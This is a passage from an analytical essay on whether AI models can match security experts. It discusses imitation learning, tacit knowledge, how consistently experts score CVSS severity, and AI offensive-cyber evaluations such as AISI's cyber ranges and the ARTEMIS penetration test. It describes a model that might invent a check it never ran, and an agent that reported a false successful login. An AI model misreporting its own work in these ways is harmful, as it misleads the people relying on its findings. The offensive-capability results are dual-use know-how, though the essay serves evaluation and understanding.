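$E$ is an average over all text, and very little of that text concerns triage, so a model may have a loss close to $E$ on text in general and still have a large irreducible error on triage. Experts who see the same inputs as the model face the same limit, so a constant above zero does not mean that they do better. Experts who do better are using other information, such as a phone call to the server's owner or a memory of a similar case. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it does not account for an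 agent that changes its inputs while it works, for example by looking up the firewall rules.

### Knowledge that appears once or twice

Some facts appear only rarely in the training data, such as an obscure technique described in one conference talk or an odd crash explained in one forum reply. Scaling can help models learn these, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues showed this for general-knowledge questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They found that models answered a question more accurately when more pretraining documents were relevant to it. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well from memory on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Letting the models look up relevant documents reduced the problem.

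Those models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from the estimate. Newer research suggests that how a fact is written also matters. Abreu and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies in 2024 to show that models could use facts more flexibly after seeing them in several phrasings. Developers can easily produce extra phrasings, so a technique described in a single talk need not stay hard for a model to recall. But paraphrasing one person's account doesn't make it more likely to be true, and it may make that person's mistake look like a consensus.

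A model may also have trouble recovering a rare fact when a common one contradicts it. Collins and Thorne use "overshadowing" for cases in which a settled body of writing becomes so dominant that models miss small changes to a question, even ones that make the usual answer nonsensical. They gave a newly invented version of the Monty Hall problem to a panel of models and a panel of people, and the two groups responded very differently. They expect models to match people on that version soon, as models did on the earlier one.

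The sheltered deployment is a small change of this kind. Nearly everything written about unchecked copies into a buffer recommends an urgent repair, and this case may differ only in a single line mentioning an earlier check. Supplying that missing fact removes the error only if the model gives it enough weight.

### Imitating someone who could see more

Missing facts cause a further problem when a model learns by imitating experts' decisions. Swamy and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study an expert who acts on information that the imitator never sees. In their setting, the expert's action at time $t$ is

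$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, c),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's way of choosing, $s_t$ is the situation that both can observe, and $c$ is a context that only the expert can see and that stays fixed throughout the episode. In the buffer example, $s_t$ is the code and the report, and $c$ is whether the earlier check exists. The analyst knows about the check and closes the report, but the archive shows only that the analyst closed it.

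A reader of the archive can infer a good deal from this. If analysts close such reports only when the deployment is sheltered, then

$$P(\text{sheltered} \mid \text{an analyst closed the report}) = 1.$$

Suppose a model trained on the archive handles a new report, and the only evidence available is that 70 per cent of these deployments are sheltered. The model guesses that this one is and writes "no repair needed". The guess adds no information, so the probability that the deployment is sheltered is still 0.7. But in the archive, analysts wrote such sentences after checking. A model that continues the text in the usual way may therefore treat its own guess as an analyst's finding, and may even describe a check that never happened.

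Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call errors of this kind delusions and trace them to the model treating its own actions as evidence about the world. They propose training the model to treat its actions as interventions, which reveal nothing about the hidden context, and to learn about that context only from what happens next. Making an imitator larger does not by itself solve the problem, because the inference it has learned is correct for the archive and goes wrong only when the model acts in the analyst's place.

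Swamy and colleagues are more hopeful about cases in which the context becomes clear over time, such as when a responder can work out from later events how far an intruder has got. They show that learners who practise and have their own actions corrected can recover from a bad start, while learners trained only on an expert's records may just repeat their earlier actions. This supports the argument for giving machines their own experience, provided it includes finding out that a guess was wrong.

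The fixed context poorly matches a real incident, where somebody may change a firewall rule or the intruder may move to another machine. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) use a more general framework, which lets the context change during an episode and includes the setting of Swamy and colleagues as a special case. Both derive limits on how far an imitator can fall short of the expert.

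### Explaining experts from what they did

The prospects are much better if the record includes everything the expert saw. The expert may be unable to explain a decision, but a model can compare hundreds of decisions with the situations that led to them. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used short conversations in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake. An earlier team had asked experienced tutors how they would reply in these conversations, and interviewed four of them to produce a three-step guide to their reasoning.

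Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 320 of the conversations with replies from both novice and expert tutors, and asked it to write a guide to the experts' way of thinking. One version could have any number of steps, and another had to have three, like the human guide. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a guide without seeing any conversations. It then used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded.

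The team also recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and gave each person either one of the guides or no guide. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Cho and colleagues compared these participants' replies with expert replies to the same mistakes, this time only on usefulness and care.

| Guide | GPT-4o's score compared with no guide | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
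| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | +0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | +0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, any number of steps | +0.72 | −0.09 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the conversations did better than the experts' own guide in both experiments. Novices using it scored about the same as experts, although Cho and colleagues note that their estimate is too uncertain to establish equality. GPT-4o's replies with this guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' replies. One to three conversations were not enough to beat the experts reliably. With more conversations, scores rose above the experts' and then levelled off, which suggests that the model was extracting something from the experts' behaviour.

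It is less clear what the model extracted. The freely written guide, which told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, beat the experts' guide mostly on tone. Its lead on usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. General tips from two university teaching websites did about as well overall, although the conversation-based guide scored higher on usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. Instead, GPT-4o scored its own work. Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54).

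When Cho and colleagues repeated the tutoring-reply experiment with two Claude models from 2025, the main findings held. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from 2024, none of the guides improved on having no guide. This suggests that better models can recover more from the same records, which supports the case for scaling, at least up to the limit of what the records contain.

That limit mattered little here because the experts had replied to a written conversation, which the model could also read. A security team could run a similar experiment by giving a model a thousand closed alerts and asking it to explain how the senior analysts decide. If the analysts worked only from the alert and the logs, the model might find patterns they could not describe. But if they closed half the alerts after phoning someone, the model could easily invent a pattern in the logs to explain decisions that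 depended on the calls.

### Whether a model can hold tacit knowledge

Whether a guide of this kind captures tacit knowledge depends on what the term means. Budding uses Martin Davies's definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes something inside the system that causes its behaviour, even though the rule is not written out anywhere. Davies sets three conditions:

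- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that share a relevant meaning.
- Those inputs must have something in common that brings the mechanism into play.

The second condition separates tacit knowledge from memorising. One network could memorise a thousand sentences about the Eiffel Tower one by one, while another could use a single mechanism for all of them. Both would give the same answers, but changing the second network's mechanism would change all its answers about the tower at once. Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to differently worded questions, which is evidence of a shared mechanism.

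Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition because their internal pattern for a word such as "coffee" changes with context. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar enough to lead to the same processing, though she considers the evidence for this preliminary. Her examples are facts about landmarks, which are easy to state, so they don't show that models have learned anything experts cannot put into words. Her account suggests that researchers could test for such knowledge by looking for one mechanism that affects a model's judgement on many different flaws, altering it, and checking whether all those judgements change together.

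Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, proposes a correction to Polanyi. In Cheng's view, tacit knowledge is hard to write down because its details depend on one another continuously, not because there are too many of them, as is usually said. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese text, whose best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the last cut and the wear on the blade, which all keep changing. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules can capture this, but that a network with continuous parameters can learn it from examples.

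If he is right, experts' inability to state their knowledge is no reason to think a model lacks it, which weakens the argument from experience. But his proof is not convincing. He argues that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system (a program built from rules that specialists supplied), and that no such set can exist because expert systems have proved weaker than language models. The failure of the rule sets that people wrote in the 1980s does not show that every possible rule set would fail. He reports no experiment. The tutoring study also suggests that some knowledge experts fail to state can be written as eight readable steps, although it cannot show how much knowledge those steps leave out.

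Chuma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tacit knowledge: the kind a person can put into words when asked a new question, and the kind that disappears when a person tries to state it, as when a pianist falters by thinking about individual fingers. The tutors' habit of praising effort is the first kind. An analyst's sense that an alert looks wrong might be either, and we can only find out by asking analysts to explain it.

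Collins and Thorne's objection concerns where the knowledge comes from, so it still applies even if Budding and Cheng are both right about what a network can hold. If experts at the frontier share most of their knowledge in conversation, models trained on publications are weakest on new problems. In security, an example would be a new kind of attack in its first days, when the responders who understand it are still discussing it among themselves and have published nothing.

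## How reliable the human experts are

The quality of experts' decisions determines both what a model can learn from their records and the standard it would have to meet. If people with ten years' experience rate a flaw no more accurately than people with two, a model could match them without any substitute for those ten years. Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for intuitive expertise, a regular environment and long practice with clear feedback, help predict which security tasks people can learn to do well.

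### Where the two conditions hold

Exploit development comes closest to meeting both conditions. The same input usually has the same effect on the same version of a program, and the developer sees within minutes whether the attack worked. A failed attempt is less informative, since a better one might have succeeded, but someone who makes thousands of attempts still gets a lot of accurate feedback.

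| Task | How regular the environment is | What feedback experts get |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing exploits | High | Quick and clear when an attack works |
| Judging exploitability in one deployment | High until someone changes the configuration | Clear, but only if somebody tests that deployment |
| Triage | Mixed: backups and other routine jobs recur, but intruders try to look like them | Quick for alerts passed on, rare for alerts dismissed |
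| Rating severity | The scale has fixed rules, but no event corresponds to a score | Colleagues' opinions |
| Judging an organisation's risk | Low: attackers change their targets and methods | Slow and partial |
| Responding to an incident | Mixed: intruders reuse methods, but organisations differ | Some within hours, none on the strategy not chosen |

An invented example shows how little a manager learns from a year without a breach. Suppose a well-run company has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, and a badly run one has a 15 per cent chance. If someone starts out thinking the two equally likely, then after $n$ years without a breach the odds that the company is well run are

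$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.85}\right)^{n} \text{ to } 1.$$

One year without a breach raises the probability that a company is well run from 50 to about 53 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent takes 20 such years, and attackers will change their methods before then. A breach is more informative, but there is still a one-in-four chance that the breached company was well run and unlucky.

Analysts doing triage get more practice, but most of it is on false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which Dutt and colleagues trained two groups of people on simulated alarms. Real threats made up 52 per cent of the alarms for one group and 12 per cent for the other. Both groups then judged a set in which 32 per cent were real. The group trained on more threats caught more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms. An analyst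 whose alarms mostly come from backups and misconfigured printers is learning in conditions closer to those of the 12 per cent group.

Better feedback helps people learn, but it can leave them less prepared for new attacks. *Training for the Unknown* describes an experiment in which 160 people learned to spot a specific attack among network events. After each trial, some participants saw exactly which events they had missed or wrongly flagged, while others saw only numerical summaries of their performance. Those who got detailed feedback learned faster and detected attacks more accurately, as Kahneman and Klein would expect. But when the attack was new, those who had seen only summaries did better. The paper suggests that people search less thoroughly when a situation looks familiar. The participants were trainees on a simplified task, and analysts with years of varied practice may be different.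 Still, the result raises a doubt about Spafford's argument, which assumes that experience prepares people for cases unlike any they have seen.

### How consistently people score severity

Experts can be expected to learn least from practice in severity scoring, because no later event shows them that a score was wrong. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant read descriptions of four weaknesses, from a set of eight, and scored them under version 3.1, in which a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw and a formula turns the answers into a base score.

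The team focused on three of those questions, which experienced raters had said often cause arguments. Attack Vector is where an attacker must be to exploit the flaw. User Interaction is whether a victim has to do something first. Scope is whether the damage extends beyond the faulty component's security boundary. Several of the flaws allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker uses a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. The "reflected" kind requires the victim to click a malicious link, while the "stored" kind sits in a page and runs for everyone who opens it.

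| Question | Flaw | Correct answer under the official guidance | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack Vector | Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Attack Vector | Interception of network traffic | Network | About 60% |
| User Interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | Required | 76% |
| User Interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | Required | 58% |
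| Scope | Both kinds of cross-site scripting | Changed | About 40% |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database flaw | Unchanged | About 60% |

People disagreed about whether opening a web page counts as an interaction in stored cross-site scripting. Their answers had an agreement coefficient of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Scope results are worse than they look, because about 60 per cent chose "unchanged" for all five flaws, whether or not it was correct. As a group, the raters hardly responded to the flaw. A majority vote would have got both cross-site scripting flaws wrong, and a model trained to imitate these raters would learn the same mistake. One participant compared asking people for their opinions to tossing coins.

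Nine months later, 59 of the participants each scored two of the same weaknesses again. Of these 118 new ratings, 51 fell into a different severity category, such as "high" instead of "medium", and 68 per cent of the participants changed the category of at least one weakness. Differences in knowledge might explain why two experts disagree, but not why the same person gives different answers to the same description.

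Years of using CVSS had no measurable effect on how many answers a participant got right. People did better if they normally consulted the official documents while scoring, and better still if they could answer questions about difficult cases in those documents. Almost a third had never read the documents. This is roughly what the feedback condition predicts, but other studies support it less clearly. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Allodi and colleagues, which they say found that accuracy increased with work experience. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students specialising in security. In a larger 2015 survey of 384 participants, Holm and Afridi found that 38 per cent of ratings differed in severity from NVD's.

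The survey probably overstates how much raters disagree in general. Its designers chose questions they expected to cause trouble, and for the second round they picked flaws people had scored less consistently in the first. The other two weaknesses in that round were minor, and some participants thought they should not have a CVSS score at all. "Correct" also meant only that an answer matched the official guidance. Someone can forget the rule about opening a web page and still know that the flaw is dangerous. One participant admitted picking an arbitrary answer to force a score down to "low", so they had evidently judged the severity first. The results are good evidence that experts apply the scale inconsistently, but weaker evidence that they can't tell a serious flaw from a minor one.

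Clearer rules might reduce some of the inconsistency. Goldfarb and colleagues kept revising their standards for judging AI-written news answers until different experts could apply them consistently. The experts' agreement on neutrality then reached 0.72, on a measure that corrects for chance. Security raters with equally explicit standards might reach similar agreement, which would be useful, but their scores would not necessarily be a better guide to which flaws cause harm.

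### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

People can observe, at least in part, whether attackers exploit a flaw. FIRST, the organisation behind CVSS, also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. It uses data such as the flaw's age, its vendor, online mentions and whether exploit code is public, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), written by EPSS's developers, reports that the third version, built from 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, was a better guide than CVSS to which flaws to repair.

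The developers were assessing their own system, so an outside comparison is useful. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, imagined a team that could examine only 5 per cent of newly published flaws. They reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5 per cent under each system. They counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days, leaving out flaws already in the catalogue.

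| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Selected under each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later listed as exploited | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, selected by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5 per cent would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the first group. CVSS did better, but it gives so many flaws the same high score that it hardly ranks them. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 selected flaws were among those tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to choose among these by publication date. The luckiest choice would have raised the CVSS total from five to nine, still well below 16. For early 2026, with only 11 exploited flaws, either system could come out ahead depending on how the ties are broken.

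One flaw from December 2025 shows the difference. A week after publication, it had a severity score of 9.9 from an outside provider and a 3.5 per cent chance of exploitation according to EPSS. By day 30, the study was using NVD's own severity score of 8.8, which was too low for the CVSS selection, and the EPSS estimate had risen to 64 per cent. In March, CISA listed the flaw as exploited.

The comparison shows how well a simple model can predict attacks when it has outcomes to learn from, which human raters mostly lack. It doesn't show that a statistical model predicts attacks better than an analyst would, because nobody asked analysts to predict them. CVSS measures severity, and *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced EPSS, criticizes the misuse of CVSS as a measure of risk.

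EPSS has limits too. It missed more than half of the exploited flaws in both groups, and attackers may have used others that CISA never listed. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not account for an organisation's own protections or how much damage an attack would do. If the faulty name function were in the catalogue, EPSS would give the sheltered and exposed deployments the same score.

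### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

Estimates of an organisation's risk usually can't be checked against a list of outcomes, so researchers compare models with experts instead. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, did this with the Delphi method, a procedure for combining expert opinions in which experts make separate estimates and give their reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. They replaced all the people with language models. Each panel was one model playing five characters, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence specialist and a compliance officer.

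They gave these panels questions that Murray and colleagues had already put to two panels of human cybersecurity experts. The experts had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with a language model's help, if the chance without it was 25 per cent. The researchers indicated how capable the model was by describing the hardest task it could solve from five security competition puzzles, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken.

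| Panels compared | Average difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human Panel A | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human Panel A | 12.8 |
| Human Panel A and human Panel B | 16.6 |

GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one human panel than the two human panels were to each other. The largest gap between models and people was on a puzzle called "Unbreakable", where the model panels estimated 51 to 61 per cent and the human panels 30 to 39 per cent. Experts in the original study had noticed that the solving time made this puzzle look harder than it was, and Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap. This is only one puzzle, but if they are right, some of the experts questioned misleading evidence that skewed the models' estimates, which is the sort of thing people expect experience to teach.

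The model panel's 5.0-point gap from Panel A is impressive only if Panel A was right. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so the model panel must be at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth, or whether both were far from it. Models are also trained on many of the same threat reports that experts read, so the two may agree because they share a mistake.

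For yes-or-no judgements, it is easy to work out how little agreement guarantees. Suppose an expert is right in a share $a$ of cases, and a model agrees with the expert in a share $g$. If $a + g$ is at least 1, the model's own accuracy can be anywhere from

$$a + g - 1 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - |a - g|.$$

A model that agrees 80 per cent of the time with an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time could itself be right anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent of the time. Its accuracy depends on whether it disagrees with the expert when the expert is right or wrong, which can only be determined by checking their judgements against independent outcomes.

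Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement only as supporting evidence, and they also tested the panels on a question with known answers, the success rates of AI agents on three security benchmarks. The panels saw the other agents' results and had to predict a missing one. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other results. The predictions became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were evidently using that information. But benchmark results are far more regular than attackers' behaviour, so predicting a missing score well is weak evidence of being able to judge a hospital's risk. The panels' stated ranges also contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark and model.

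A second set of expert estimates, about ransomware, shows how researchers can end up correcting only the model mistakes that experts don't share. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, at $550,000 each. The question was about the amount paid, but most of the model panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed because the answers were far from the human ones. They reworded the question, and GPT-5.1's estimates then came within 6 per cent of the human median. The rewording was sensible, but if the experts had misread the question in the same way, comparing the answers would not have revealed the mistake.

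Five characters played by one model are also much less than five independent opinions. On the ransomware questions, after the mediator's summary, the characters differed by 0.5 points on average, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.4.

### Experts in their own setting

People who value experience can fairly object that these studies take experts out of the setting where they perform well. A survey participant scores a flaw in an unfamiliar system from a short description, whereas an analyst at work knows the system and can ask colleagues about it. Wunder and colleagues found that more than half of raters said colleagues always or often review their scores, and most said they consult a colleague when unsure. Participants also complained about missing context, most often when judging how much damage a flaw could do. However, missing context doesn't explain the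 results in the table, because the team chose questions that depend little on context, and participants called User Interaction unclear for lack of it in only three comments.

An experiment on attack detection gives the objection better support. In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) had people with and without security knowledge monitor a simple simulated network. Those with knowledge were better at recognising malicious events and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Their knowledge helped less in deciding whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez conclude that this decision also requires familiarity with the particular network. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the smaller benefit of general security knowledge, because the groups they describe did not differ in familiarity with the network.

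Fieldwork fits this division. *I know my network*, by Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, distinguishes expertise that intrusion analysts share from expertise specific to their own situation, and finds that analysts collaborate far more than people had assumed. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* even says that schools cannot train people for this work, because every network is different and even experienced analysts must learn a new one on the job. These findings describe how analysts work but don't measure how often they are right.

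If, as the objection implies, experts are good mainly because they know their own network, then much of what a model lacks is local knowledge, which an organisation can supply. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* reports that analysts make the most errors just after a change of shift, when someone who has spent 12 hours learning the context of that day's alerts goes home. The incoming analyst may be equally experienced but doesn't know what happened during the previous shift.

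## Evidence from finding flaws and simulated attacks

Researchers can check whether a flaw reported by a model is real and whether a model has broken into a test network. They therefore don't have to rely on agreement with experts, as they do for estimates of risk. Models have also improved most visibly at finding flaws and attacking test networks.

### Knowing the answers

Exams are the simplest tests to run. RSAC's *Human Experts Can't Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes a multiple-choice quiz at a large security conference in 2025, where 279 attendees competed against 39 language models. The models did better on all 21 topics. People got nearly 33 per cent of their answers wrong, and only three models did worse. People got 19 per cent wrong on law, their best topic, which was more than the 17 per cent the models got wrong on open-source tools, their worst.

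The attendees were volunteers who answered about nine questions each, so they may not represent security experts well. Nearly half of conference attendees report ten or more years' experience, but that figure covers everyone at the conference, not just those who chose to play.

The format is a bigger limitation. Each question came with four answers, so a player only had to recognise the right one. RSAC notes that models are much less accurate when they get the same questions without the options. Whoever wrote the quiz had also decided what was worth asking, whereas an analyst looking at the customer-name function has to think to ask, unprompted, whether the nightly import job goes through the check.

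### What "expert-level" means in the British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can act on what they know. Many of its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a self-contained system to retrieve hidden text (the flag). AISI grades these tasks at four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The lowest level would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, to use AISI's example. AISI equates apprentice level with less than a year of experience, and says that expert tasks typically require ten years or more. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts expert level at "up to 10 years", so the figure is evidently approximate.

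The years of experience assigned to a task describe the people it is intended for. Someone who spends ten years learning a difficult technique also learns which warnings customers ignore and which alarms are usually false, but a capture-the-flag task requires only the technique. A model that solves expert tasks can therefore do technically hard work without having had a human career. This is evidence against the claim that scaled models can't learn such techniques, but it doesn't show whether the model knows the rest of what an expert learns in those years.

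Models reached this level quickly. AISI reports that in late 2023 models completed apprentice tasks 9 per cent of the time. By 2025 they did so 50 per cent of the time, and a model had completed an expert task for the first time. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

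Each capture-the-flag task tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a real attack on a company may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that begins with surveying a company's network and ends with controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

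The Last Ones is an easier target than most companies. The attacker starts with access to the network, which is small and contains a route that the designers planted. Nobody is watching for intruders, no defensive software stops them, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. So AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

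### How quickly the results improved

AISI also measures progress by how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. Each task in a set of narrow security challenges has an estimate of how long it would take a human expert, and AISI works out the length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this was 16 minutes. If the length doubles every $T$ months, then after $t$ months it has grown from $h_0$ to

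$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{t/T}.$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that $T$ was eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in the length from a factor of about 2.8 to nearly six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

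By then, few of the test's tasks were still difficult for the models. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, although AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Experts had made timed attempts at only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times were estimates. The pre-Mythos trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But a claim that a model can now do many hours of expert work rests on very few tasks.

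### Zero Energy

Some of the objections to The Last Ones don't apply to Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the attacker tries to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that two of the three OpenAI models AISI tested solved it.

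| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
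| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are unlikely to be luck. Even a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

How the models succeeded matters more for the argument from experience. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) draws on AISI's technical report, which describes how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned across systems and built their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur adds that the models had no internet access, so they could not look anything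 up.

When Ptacek forecast that agents would take over most vulnerability research, the best objection he heard was that they only produce variations on documented themes. Zero Energy had no intended solution to recognise, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the models' work as original, experimental security research. But AISI might describe a clever combination of known methods the same way. The runs are good evidence that models can solve hard problems nobody has solved for them, but weaker evidence that they can rediscover the techniques the best exploit developers keep to themselves. They also support the view that machines can gain experience of their own, since the models learned a good deal about the network by experimenting on it.

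Conditions on Zero Energy still favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual safeguards. Each machine had endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity, but no security team was there to investigate or respond to alerts. Help Net Security notes that an important group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network had no cloud identity services, real users or neglected old equipment, so it lacked some of a real company's defences and much of its clutter. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials.

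According to The Jakarta Post, AISI says its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for this network, because more computing power or better tools might have improved the models' results. They might still do worse against a real company, which might have a security team and would not give them the same head start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

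### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on a live network of about 8,000 machines in a large university's computer science department. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They gave the same task to several existing agents and to their own system, ARTEMIS.

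ARTEMIS is a scaffold, meaning the software around a model that organises its work. One model supervises others and gives each a job, such as investigating a promising machine. The scaffold keeps notes so the work can continue for many hours, and it tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran one version with GPT-5 throughout and another with several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 doing the detailed work. They counted only the first ten hours of each run and scored findings on technical difficulty and likely harm.

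| Participant | Valid findings | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

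The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The only person to beat it had researched the network extensively from outside before getting the official equipment, which may have widened the gap. But the scoring rewarded technical complexity more than ordinary security tests do, and two professionals found 13 valid flaws to the agent's nine. With one run of each version and so few people, the exact order means little. Still, an agent built from 2025 models could clearly compete with good professionals on this task.

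People were much better at knowing whether they had found something. Only two of their 71 submissions were invalid, compared with seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS tried default passwords and the server sent it back to the login page, but it reported a successful login because the server had returned a success code. A person looking at the screen would have noticed the login page immediately.

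ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control product with a web page. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with that product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. Lin and colleagues found more generally that the best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to keep pursuing a weakness to see what further access it gave them. But working without a graphical interface could be an advantage. Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that no professional did. The professionals' browsers refused to load its outdated page, and they gave up. ARTEMIS could also investigate several machines at once, whereas one professional noted a weak server and never went back to it.

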